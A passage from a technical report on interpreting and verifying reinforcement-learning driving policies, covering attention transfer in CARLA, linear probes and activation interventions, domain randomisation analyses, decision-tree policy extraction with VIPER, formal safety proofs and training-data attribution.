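*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Uddin, Raza and colleagues, CVPR 2026) applies a similar idea to CARLA. The policy receives a graph that connects the car to other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and lane markings, and an attention weight sets how much each one influences the decision. During transfer, training reduces the differences between the source and target towns in the policy's action probabilities, its pattern of attention weights and its estimates of its own uncertainty.

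The policy trained in Town10HD at night, in rain and fog. In Town02, the full method succeeded in 85.0% of episodes, compared with 72.1% for the "policy learning" variant and 80.3% for the "source domain" variant. It also collided less often, at 0.005 times per kilometre, compared with 0.007 and 0.006 for those variants.

The slides for the conference talk do not give the number of test episodes. With 100 episodes per variant, the gap of 4.7 percentage points could easily arise by chance, though the gap of 12.9 points probably would not. With 1,000 episodes per variant, both gaps would be convincing.

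Some of the scores on the slides are also hard to reconcile. For the other two towns, the driving score equals the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 100. The same calculation for Town02 gives 84.1 × 0.94 ≈ 79, but the slides list 214.3. The infraction score doesn't follow from its stated formula either. That formula divides each type of incident per kilometre by 0.02, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies the answers. With 0.005 collisions, 0.003 departures from the road and 0.001 timeouts, it gives:

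0.75 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61

The slides list 0.94. In the source town, they show no collisions, departures or timeouts, yet 8.8% of episodes did not succeed. The Town02 scores may use another scale, so the figure of 214.3 can't be reliably compared with driving scores from other CARLA studies. The three variants rank in the same order on every measure.

Uddin and colleagues call the network's attention "causal", but their experiments do not establish that. The network is designed to give more weight to road users that are near and clearly detected. When the researchers removed the part that adjusts attention for uncertainty, collisions rose from 0.006 to 0.008 per kilometre and the car kept less closely to its lane. This shows that the part helps, but not that the car brakes because of a pedestrian with a high weight. The design could also endanger a child half hidden behind a parked car in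 fog, because the network would give less weight to someone the sensors detect poorly.

Matching attention between towns assumes that the same things deserve attention in both, which was untrue for the policy that braked for stripes. The attention weights would be fairly simple to test in CARLA. An engineer could delete one road user at a time, as in the Toybox experiments, and check whether deleting those with the highest weights changes the car's braking and steering the most. The slides leave stronger causal modelling with interventions to future work.

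## Examining the network's internal representations

Erasing a pedestrian from an image shows whether the car stops braking, but not what the network computes between the image and the brake command. An engineer who has the policy's weights can record these intermediate computations. For every image, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, its *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. If a policy carried knowledge about pedestrians from one town to another, the activations should contain some trace of it.

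### Reading a concept from a layer

The engineer could show the same images to the policy before and after transfer and compare the activations to see which layers retraining changed most. She also needs to know what the activations represent, because a small change can stop the car from braking, while a large one can be harmless if the next layer changed to compensate.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads one concept from a layer. To build one for "pedestrian ahead", she runs the policy on several thousand images, labels each image, records the activations z, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b:

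reading = w·z + b

A positive probe reading means "pedestrian ahead". The policy's weights stay frozen. Probes need so little computation that they can run while a robot is working. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them to monitor a robot policy built on a vision-language model.

An engineer should make two checks before trusting a probe's result. The first is that the test set has equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians, because if pedestrians appear in 2% of the images, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time. The second is to train another probe on the raw images. If it does as well as the first probe, the concept was easy to read from the pixels, and the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what the policy learned.

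### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information in a layer that the policy doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two activations, s for how clearly the network detects painted stripes and p for how clearly it detects a pedestrian, and the policy's braking score equals s. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers p exactly, but the car won't brake for a pedestrian who crosses away from the stripes.

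To find out whether it does, the engineer can change the activations while the policy runs and see whether the action follows. To give the probe any reading r she likes, she replaces z with:

z′ = z + (r − w·z − b) · w/‖w‖²

This moves the activations along the probe's weights just far enough to produce the new reading. In the made-up layer, it changes p but not s, so the braking score stays the same and she correctly concludes that the policy ignores pedestrians.

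The test can still mislead her if the probe learned to respond to stripes as well as pedestrians. Suppose she trained it in a town where people cross only on stripes, so s and p were always equal. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data, and common training methods would settle on (0.5, 0.5). Raising this probe's reading by 1 raises both s and p by 1. If the car brakes because of the stripes, she will wrongly conclude that it brakes for pedestrians. To avoid this, she has to train the probe on scenes with all four combinations of stripes and pedestrian, which she can build in a simulator.

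As with blurred images, the policy may also react because the activations are unlike any that a real image would produce, so random changes of the same size are a useful comparison.

### Which concepts to look for

A probe finds only concepts that someone has labeled, so the choice of concepts matters. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) proposes three requirements for a concept that explains a sequence of decisions. The concept should match how people think about the task, relate to the goal, and apply to many situations. In chess, "higher Q-value" fails the first requirement and "knight in A4" fails the second, while "king safety" meets all three. By this standard, "pedestrian in the car's path" is a stronger concept than "pedestrian ahead" because it shows why the pedestrian matters.

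One program matches each move in a game to a written explanation, such as that the move blocks an opponent's win. In a study with 75 people, those who watched an expert agent play Connect 4 with these explanations improved their play significantly more than people who saw no explanation, only the moves, or the moves with their values. In a study with 105 people on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the explanations worked best when the program left out minor concepts and merged repeated ones.

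However, a separate model produces the explanations from the state of the game, without using the agent's internals. It was trained on labels based on expert knowledge, so its explanations describe what a good player would intend by the move. Like a surrogate model, it may therefore be unfaithful to the agent. The studies wouldn't reveal this because they measured only how well people played.

### Plans and goals inside game-playing agents

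The most complete demonstration of probing and intervention in reinforcement learning uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent with no built-in model of the game planned ahead.

For each square of the board, the researchers trained probes on the network's internal representations to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that these events would never happen. Each probe had only 160 weights, which limited how much it could compute on its own, and it did far better than a probe given the board directly. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from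 boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, which is consistent with the agent using the time to improve a plan.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added the probe's "never" weights to the activations for squares on the short route, and added a direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, and the percentage when they used random weights instead.

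| What the researchers redirected | Layer | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses the routes it represents. The comparison matters because meaningless changes sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels in most cases, as the last column shows. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that most of the levels Bush and colleagues used need no long-term planning, and tests its own probes on harder ones.

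Researchers have also located a goal in this way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined an agent from the research on goal misgeneralisation, a network that guides a mouse to cheese. They found eleven channels (groups of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the mouse by editing them. The network also had other goals that depended on the situation, so an engineer who found only the cheese channels could have predicted the wrong destination.

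Both kinds of agent operate on a small grid, and their activations keep its layout, so the researchers knew which activations corresponded to each square. In a driving network that works from camera images, the activations are not laid out as a map of the road.

### What domain randomisation does to a network

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) compared networks trained with and without randomised visuals. They trained two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball using a small camera image. Some agents also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints. For half the agents, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every step.

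They then tested the agents with misleading objects, dim light, reflections and a shifted camera. They examined the networks using saliency maps and pictures of what activates each filter, and by removing individual parts. In one test they froze the network's memory, which carries information from one step to the next, at its average value. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for the last column.

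| Arm and inputs | Randomised training | Normal test | Red cube added | Memory frozen | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, camera | No | 100 | 77.5 | 98.8 | 0.68 |
| | Yes | 98.3 | 91.3 | 65.8 | 0.92 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | No | 100 | 24.3 | 99.0 | 0.45 |
| | Yes | 99.7 | 96.3 | 83.8 | 1.15 |
| Jaco, camera | No | 99.5 | 27.4 | 91.9 | 0.68 |
| | Yes | 65.0 | 63.6 | 42.2 | 0.73 |
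| Jaco, camera and joints | No | 99.5 | 25.8 | 94.3 | 0.66 |
| | Yes | 99.1 | 97.0 | 74.6 | 1.37 |

Most agents trained without randomisation had apparently learned to look for something red, and a red cube misled them. Randomisation largely fixed this, but it helped much less with changes unlike those in training. When the researchers moved the camera by 20 cm, no agent succeeded more than 40% of the time.

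A policy can also overfit to the randomisation itself. The Jaco agent that used only the camera succeeded almost every time on randomised images but only 65% of the time on the simulator's plain default images, which ought to be easier.

*Entanglement* measures how much the activations from different test conditions overlap, here in the memory layer. A high score means that the network responds similarly in, say, dim and normal light. Despite its name, entanglement does not measure whether concepts such as "ball" and "arm" are mixed up. A high score could help an inspector, because a probe trained in one condition is more likely to work in another, but it also makes the activations less useful for detecting that conditions have changed. Dai and colleagues compressed the activations to two dimensions before calculating the scores, which may have affected the overlap.

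The randomised agents' greater use of memory is a clearer obstacle to interpretation. Freezing the memory reduced their success rates by 16 to 33 percentage points, and the other agents' by at most 8. An engineer who examines one image at a time would miss whatever the policy remembers from earlier ones. Pictures of the filters could also mislead her. One filter in a randomised Jaco agent looked unused because its picture was almost black, but removing it reduced success from 81% to 72%. Training that helps transfer may therefore make a policy harder to interpret, although Dai and colleagues did not test this with probes or with people.

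Theory also suggests that policies trained with domain randomisation need memory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one of which matches reality. The agent enters one of these worlds at the start of each episode without knowing which. The best policy uses its experience so far to work out which world it is in, for example by noticing how the car responds to the brakes. This explains memory of physical properties such as friction better than it explains Dai and colleagues' result, because the colours in their experiment changed at every step and gave the agent nothing lasting to identify. Memory may instead have helped their agent combine information from several confusing images.

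Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the return such a policy loses by not knowing its environment grows no faster than roughly √H over H steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. One condition is that the agent can always get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. They give an example where this condition fails and the loss grows in proportion to H. A fatal collision also violates the condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the accidents that matter most. The theory still suggests a test for a driving policy trained on roads with varying grip. An engineer could probe its memory for "slippery road" and measure how many seconds of driving in the rain it takes for the reading to change.

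### Inside driving policies

There is little equivalent work on driving, and it is recent. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, note that apart from displaying attention, researchers rarely apply such methods to networks that drive directly from sensor data. They knew of no method besides their own that breaks such a network's activations into concepts. A few months later, another team also believed it was the first to do this for driving.

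*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this report's subject because one of its policies was trained with reinforcement learning. That policy drove in a simulator built from recorded traffic and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. Jeon and colleagues trained probes to predict where each nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and compared this policy with one that imitated recorded drivers.

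The probes' signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second before a collision. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. The policies appeared to represent the dangerous vehicle too late to avoid it, although the evidence for the reinforcement-learning policy is thin because it rarely crashed. Both policies also left the road more often when the researchers removed all other traffic, even though this should have made driving easier. They apparently depended on the presence of other cars, which could cause problems in towns with less traffic.

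The researchers then changed the network's prediction for another vehicle, for instance to show it crossing the car's path, and used a second probe to read the car's planned route. The reinforcement-learning policy's plan changed in 37 of 58 cases. This suggests that the policy uses its predictions, but the researchers measured only the plan the probe read, not what the car did. Only five of the 58 cases tested whether correcting a wrong prediction would fix the plan.

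The other studies mainly use *sparse autoencoders*, which need no labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and describes each set of activations as a combination of a few of those features. People name a feature after looking at the scenes that activate it, so they may discover a cue that nobody thought to probe for. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing features linked to errors improved scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining.

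In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a pedestrian concept. Their planner learned from recorded driving, using one front camera, the car's recent movement and the intended route. They used an image-editing program to add pedestrians or stop signs, or turn green lights red, and recorded which of the planner's internal features changed. They then increased those features directly and measured whether the planner braked more.

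The two results agreed in direction for 61% of the changes, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between them was 0.172, so the strength of a feature's response to the edited image explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking (0.172² ≈ 0.03). Many features that respond to a pedestrian therefore seem to have little effect on braking, as in the made-up layer above, although the planner never drove in these tests.

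The choice of edits also matters for transfer. To keep the images realistic, the program added pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible. A feature that responds to any pedestrian and one that responds only to pedestrians on crosswalks would therefore respond the same way to these images.

Researchers have also changed the activations of models that describe driving scenes in words. In one example from *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), this made a model report a truck's left blinker as its right one. The model was not steering a car, so the example shows an effect only on its description.

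### A before-and-after test for pedestrians

No published study appears to have tracked a concept through the transfer of a reinforcement-learning driving policy, but the methods exist and an engineer could combine them in the CARLA simulator. The first section described a policy trained in a town where people cross at crosswalks and then retrained in one where they cross anywhere. To study that policy, the engineer would need copies from before and after retraining and, for comparison, a policy trained only in the second town.

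1. She builds short driving sequences in both towns, with and without stripes and with and without a pedestrian in the car's path. The car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, clothing and lighting vary in the same way in all four groups.
2. She trains a probe for "pedestrian in the car's path" on the old policy, using only sequences from the first town. She checks it on new sequences and against a probe that sees the raw images.
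3. She applies this probe, unchanged, to the retrained policy in the second town. She also trains a new probe on the retrained policy.
4. While each policy drives, she switches the reading to "no pedestrian" when one is there, and to "pedestrian" when the road is clear. She records the braking and repeats the test with random changes of the same size.

If the old policy's braking does not respond in step 4, it never used this representation of pedestrians, and there is nothing to follow. Otherwise, the results for the retrained policy could be read as follows:

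| Old probe works | New probe works | Changing the reading changes braking | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The knowledge survived and the policy uses it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The concept survived, but braking no longer depends on it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The policy uses the concept in a new form, which it may have relearned |
| No | No | Not testable | No sign of the concept in this layer |

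Only the top row would count as good evidence that the knowledge survived. Suppose erasing the reading stops the old policy from braking in 80 of 100 scenes and the retrained policy in 74, while random changes do so in 6. Then the retrained policy has kept both the concept and its connection to the brakes. If the retrained policy's figure were 9 instead, the probe might still be just as accurate, but the knowledge would no longer protect people by making the car brake.

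If the old probe still works, that suggests the network inherited its knowledge of pedestrians, because a network that learned about them from scratch would be unlikely to represent them along the same weights. The policy trained only in the second town shows whether the transfer was needed, since it may have learned to brake for pedestrians just as well without it. If the policy is distilled into a different kind of network, the old probe may not fit the new layer. The test could then establish what the student uses but not where it learned it.

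She should also record how far away the pedestrian is when the reading first turns positive. A concept can survive transfer intact and still appear only in the last second, as the concept of a dangerous vehicle did in Jeon and colleagues' probes.

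## Turning a network into rules that can be checked

Policy extraction converts the whole policy, rather than the single concept a probe recovers, into a model small enough for a person to read or a program to check. The result is usually a decision tree, but it can also be a list of rules, a short program or an equation. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the gap to the car ahead less than 15 metres?", that ends in an action. Engineers build the smaller model by distillation, with the trained network as the teacher, so extraction is itself a form of transfer and can lose knowledge.

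### How VIPER extracts a tree

The obvious method is to fit a decision tree to recordings of the network driving. As with the imitation policies described earlier, the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from the tree's own mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that collects those missing examples:

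1. In the first round the network controls the agent, and the program records the states it visits. In every later round the latest tree is in control instead.
2. The network labels each visited state with the action it would take there.
3. The program adds these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. It gives each state a weight and draws a new training set in which heavily weighted states appear more often.
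5. A standard algorithm fits a new tree to that set, and the next round begins.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The weight in step 4 is the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst available action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

The crossing example from the first section shows what this does. The table uses the same invented numbers and adds two cases, an empty road and a person already in front of the car. In the second case, a collision is certain if the car keeps going.

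| State | Q(brake) | Q(keep going) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Person at the kerb, steps out 1 time in 100 | 4.5 | 4.555 | 0.055 |
| Person at the kerb, steps out 5 times in 100 | 4.5 | 0.775 | 3.725 |
| Person in front of the car | 4.5 | −89 | 93.5 |

One example of a person in front of the car is weighted as heavily as about 94 examples of an empty road. A small decision tree has few tests, so it cannot copy the network in every situation. Without the weights, the fitting algorithm would use those tests on the most common situations, which on most roads are uneventful driving.

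Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much return the student loses in a close relative of VIPER. If the student is accurate in the critical states, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the episode. For DAgger, the older method without weights, the bound can grow with the square of the length when a single wrong action forfeits all later reward. The proof does not strictly cover VIPER, because the usual way of fitting a tree does not meet the proof's conditions.

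Because the weights come from the network's own value estimates, they may be wrong for a new setting. Suppose the network learned in a town where people at the kerb step out 1 time in 100. It gives that state a weight of 0.055, about 1/68 of the weight the state would get in a town where the rate is 5 in 100. If engineers extract the tree in the first town and use it in the second, the tree will have learned least about a situation that has become dangerous. Some networks have only action probabilities and no Q-values. VIPER then uses the logarithms of those probabilities, so the weight reflects how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may not match how much is at stake.

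In the four tasks below, the trees scored as well as their networks or nearly so.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy version of Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, while VIPER needed 769. Even the smaller tree is too large for a person to take in, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can check them quickly. Measuring how far the Pong inputs could change before the tree changed its action took under 3 seconds per state. The equivalent check on a neural network took 12 to 649 seconds for four states and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

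### What 99% agreement can hide

A common way to judge an extracted tree is to count how often it chooses the same action as the network. Suppose they agree on 99% of 10,000 recorded decisions, of which 50 are safety-critical because a person is in front of the car. The 100 disagreements could include all 50 critical decisions. That tree would have the same agreement score as one that matched the network on all 50 and differed from it only on empty roads.

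Weighting the decisions distinguishes the two trees. With a weight of 93.5 for critical decisions and 1 for the rest, the first tree's agreement falls to 68%, while the second tree's is 99.3%. It would be simpler to report agreement on the critical decisions separately, where the first tree agrees on none of the 50 and the second on all 50, but someone has to decide which decisions are critical.

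Bastani and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which agreement with the best policy is a misleading measure of performance. A policy that differs from the best one in a single state earns no reward, while another that differs in almost every state earns nearly the maximum.

Their toy Pong experiment shows how extraction can introduce a fault. The network and the 31-node tree both earned a perfect score in testing. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas, then found a case where the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, though the researchers had no way to rule out other failures in it. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top that chose a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved that the tree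 never loses. Each check took about 5 seconds.

### Smoothness and memory

A tree can also lose qualities that a score does not measure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart into a decision tree. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and can apply any force between −3 and 3. The tree is at most seven tests deep, so it can choose from at most 128 fixed forces.

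To collect examples, they added random noise to the network's actions, which pushed the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. VIPER instead finds difficult states by letting the tree act and make errors. Adding noise is simpler, but it may not lead to the states that a particular tree's errors would.

The "physics-aware" part is an extra input they call pole urgency:

urgency = angle + K × speed of rotation

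K is a constant that sets how much the rotation matters. If K is 0.1, for example, a pole that leans 0.05 radians to the right and is falling further at 1 radian per second has an urgency of 0.15. If the pole leans just as far but is returning to upright at 0.5 radians per second, the urgency is 0. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time and would need a series of tests on angle and speed to tell these cases apart. With urgency as an input, one test is enough. For a car, the time until it reaches the vehicle ahead would combine distance and speed in a similar way.

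Both the tree and the network kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but the tree switched the direction of the force rapidly while the network pushed smoothly. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this chattering could wear out real hardware. In a car it would also mean repeated, abrupt braking, and a score based only on staying upright or avoiding collisions would not reflect that.

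Fifty successful episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, so they do not mathematically prove the tree's stability, although the paper claims they do. The paper also reports inconsistent angles, saying both that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians and that it stays within a failure limit of 0.209 radians. The experiment does not show how much the urgency input helped, because the paper does not compare the tree with one that lacks it.

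Converting a network into a tree will probably also lose the network's memory. Dai and colleagues found that policies trained with domain randomisation relied on earlier images, which a tree cannot do if it receives only the current observation. If a network infers from the last few seconds of braking that the road is slippery, an engineer would have to give the tree that information, for example by adding recent deceleration to its inputs.

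### Replacing the network or explaining it

An engineer can use an extracted decision tree to control the car, or leave the network in control and use the tree to explain its decisions. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes interpretable design from interpretable surrogate models.

If the decision tree controls the car instead of the network, its rules are the policy, so they describe it faithfully even where the tree and the network disagree. Those disagreements may make the tree's driving better or worse. Likewise, if the tree plays toy Pong, the fault in its rules is a fault in the policy, and repairing the tree removes it.

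If the network keeps driving, that fault is a false alarm, and repairing the tree does not change how the network plays. A proof that the tree is safe would not apply to the network either. If the two agree on 99% of decisions, the network still departs from the proven rules in 1 out of 100, perhaps when it matters most. A tree used this way can suggest what to test, much as a saliency map can, but an engineer has to confirm each suspicion on the network.

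Engineers in industrial control have a reason to deploy the tree. Catherine Laflamme and her co-authors point out that these engineers still rely on look-up tables, which are hard to optimise but are transparent, require little computation and fit regulatory processes. They train a network by reinforcement learning, fit a tree to it and convert the tree into a table, so the machine can use the network's knowledge without running the network.

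### A proof for overtaking

In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) applied extraction to driving. Fraunhofer IIS, the German research institute behind the work, explains the task and method in *AI framework for autonomous systems*. In this task, a car has to overtake several vehicles on a road such as a motorway and choose when to change lanes, while the vehicle ahead may also pull out to overtake.

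The researchers trained a network under a constraint that made it keep a safe distance, then extracted a tree using a version of VIPER with three safety additions. For the proof, they wrote the tree, the vehicles' movement and the definition of an accident as logical formulas. They then used a solver to check whether any combination of positions and speeds could lead to an accident when the tree was in control. If none can, the tree is safe in every situation the formulas describe.

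Schmidt and colleagues report that the policy avoids all catastrophic events and that the tree was safer than the network, even though the network had been trained for safety. A tree can be safer than the network it was extracted from if the extraction favours safe actions instead of copying every action equally. The result is encouraging because the task is recognisably driving, but it covers only one manoeuvre, and the proof holds only for linearised dynamics.

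Linearising means replacing curved relationships with straight lines that match them closely near one operating point. For example, a car's sideways speed is its forward speed times the sine of the angle at which it crosses the lane. Linearised around 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and an angle of zero, this becomes 25 times the angle. At an angle of 0.1 radians, the linear model predicts a sideways speed of 2.5 metres per second. A car travelling at 35 metres per second (126 km/h) at the same angle actually moves sideways at 3.5 metres per second, so it reaches the next lane sooner than predicted. A proof for linearised dynamics therefore needs a separate argument that the error stays small.

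### How far ahead a proof reaches

Bastani and colleagues' proof for cart-pole also used a linear approximation, and it covered only the first 10 steps of an episode. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies that pass a short check can also be proved safe for longer. They generated 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, a method that trains trees directly, and selected three from each method with nearly perfect average returns. All six passed a 10-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27 steps.

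The verifier can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe, because it deliberately overestimates which states the policy can reach. But for two of the VIPER trees, König and colleagues found actual episodes that ended in failure. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so a test of 1,000 episodes has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

Their verifier makes use of the way a tree divides up the possible states. Each path through the tests leads to a rectangular box of states in which the policy always takes the same action. The verifier begins with the set of all permitted starting states, S₀, and calculates the set of states the policy can reach after each step:

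Sᵢ₊₁ = all states f(s, π(s)) for s in Sᵢ

Here f is the rule for how the environment changes. At each step, the verifier cuts the current set along the edges of the tree's boxes, moves each piece forward under its single action, and checks whether any piece has entered an unsafe region. The number of pieces can grow quickly, which is why many of the cart-pole runs ran out of memory even though the state has only four numbers.

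VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve the policy. It traces each failure back to earlier states from which the policy might still recover, starts half of the new training episodes there, and then verifies the policy again. On cart-pole, with trees from SYMPOL, this raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without the traced states reached at least 85.2. No tree was proven safe for all 200 steps.

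With the longer proofs, performance on cart-pole dropped from an average return of 496 to 423. The researchers suggest this happened because training episodes ended at step 200, while the return was measured over 500 steps. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, 53 of 60 VESPA runs produced a policy proven to reach the goal from every permitted start, and the average return rose from 84 to 92.

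Engineers who want to keep a network can add a *shield*, a separate component that overrides the network's unsafe actions. A shield does not explain the network, and König and colleagues point out that it must itself be provably safe and has to stay in the car.

### When the proof moves to another town

A proof covers a policy together with a model of its surroundings, and transfer changes the surroundings. Suppose a tree contains the rule "if an obstacle is within 15 metres, brake fully", and the car travels at 50 km/h. On dry asphalt it slows by 7 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance is:

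speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 13.9² / 14 ≈ 13.8 metres

A solver can correctly prove that the car stops in time on dry asphalt, but that proof does not cover wet roads. If the target town has wet roads on which the car slows by only 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance becomes about 24 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h, even though it follows the same rule.

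A readable rule makes this easier to repair. An engineer can enter the new deceleration, rerun the solver, see that the rule fails and change 15 metres to 25. She could also give VESPA's verifier the target environment's dynamics and retrain the tree from the states where it fails, although König and colleagues did not test their method on a transfer between environments.

All of this requires knowing the target's dynamics, and other people's behaviour is difficult to model. Engineers can measure friction, but they can't calculate when a pedestrian will step off the kerb. They have to assume limits, such as a maximum walking speed, and the proof no longer applies if someone exceeds them.

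A proof can allow for some variation from the start. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proved that a car on a simulated motorway avoids collisions with neighbouring cars on a trip of any length, even if its reaction time and braking vary within the model. A proof that covers decelerations from 4 to 7 would include both roads in the example above. The controller was a neural network, so a formal proof does not require a tree. But such a proof shows only that the policy avoids collisions under the stated assumptions, and an engineer could not learn from it whether the network relies on stripes or pedestrians.

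### The problem with cameras

The trees above take short lists of meaningful numbers, such as a position or a speed. A small colour image of 200 by 100 pixels contains 60,000 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. A test such as "is pixel 11,402 brighter than 0.4?" is easy to follow but explains nothing, and if the pedestrian takes one step to the left, she will cover different pixels. A tree would have to be enormous to handle every position, size and coat colour.

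Researchers therefore usually use another network to turn the image into a list of objects for the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent interpretable methods for games assume such an object extractor is available. Bastani and colleagues took a similar approach with Atari Pong, where their network played from the screen but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle.

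This arrangement can remove a false cue. If the list contains pedestrians but not painted stripes, a tree that drives the car cannot test for stripes. But the object extractor may have learned in the first town that pedestrians appear near stripes, and may miss people where there are none. The car would then fail to brake even though the tree's rules were correct.

A proof about the tree would not reveal this either, because it assumes the list of objects is correct. In the Uber crash described earlier, a readable rule for pedestrians would not have triggered, because the system never classified Elaine Herzberg as one.

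### Policies that are readable from the start

Training a readable policy directly avoids what is lost in extracting rules from a network. This is difficult because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, while the result of a yes-or-no test changes abruptly. One solution is to train a "soft" tree, in which each test combines all the inputs and gives a probability of taking each branch, and then replace these with yes-or-no tests after training.

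Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* that this last step can change the policy. For example, a soft test might give a weight of 0.6 to the gap ahead and −0.5 to the speed at which the gap is closing. The usual conversion keeps only the input with the largest weight, which here is the gap. The finished tree would treat a car 20 metres ahead the same way whether it was pulling away or stopping suddenly, although the soft tree had learned to tell these apart.

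Their trees, called ICCTs, instead use sharp tests during training, with a mathematical approximation that still lets the learning algorithm adjust those tests. The tree optimized for reward is therefore the same tree used later for driving. Each path ends in a short formula for steering or acceleration rather than a fixed action, so the output can vary smoothly within each branch. This might reduce the chattering seen in the pendulum experiment.

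In six tasks, four of them simulated driving, the ICCTs performed about as well as the comparison methods or better. The largest gain, 33% in driving, was not typical. The ICCTs used 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. Paleja and colleagues also demonstrated one with 14 small physical robot cars. The results give reason to doubt that a readable policy must drive worse.

The evidence so far suggests that a readable policy loses little or no average return when a few well-chosen numbers describe the situation. The loss is larger for complicated movement, where the half-cheetah tree scored about 4% below the network and was far too large to read. The loss can also grow when engineers require a long proof, as it did on cart-pole. None of these trees drove from raw camera images in city traffic, so the loss there is unknown. For a narrow decision such as when to overtake,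 with reliable measurements of the surrounding vehicles, a team has good reason to try a readable policy first and accept a network only if there is evidence that it performs better.

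## Tracing a decision to past training experience

A tree can contain a readable rule, such as "brake if there are stripes within 20 metres", without showing where the policy learned it. *Training-data attribution* traces a decision, such as braking, back to the experiences that produced it. It is the most direct way to study where a policy's knowledge came from. Unlike a search for counterfactual inputs, it keeps the scene fixed and varies the training data.

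Let f be some measure of the policy, such as its probability of braking at one particular crossing. The influence of an experience z is then:

influence of z = f(policy trained without z) − f(policy trained on everything)

If leaving out one recorded collision lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.2, the influence is −0.7, and the decision depended heavily on that collision. Researchers can measure this influence by retraining the policy without the collision, or estimate it from an existing policy. If they kept a complete training log, they can also replay it without the collision. A retrained agent drives again and collects new experiences, whereas a replay uses the logged experiences in their original order.

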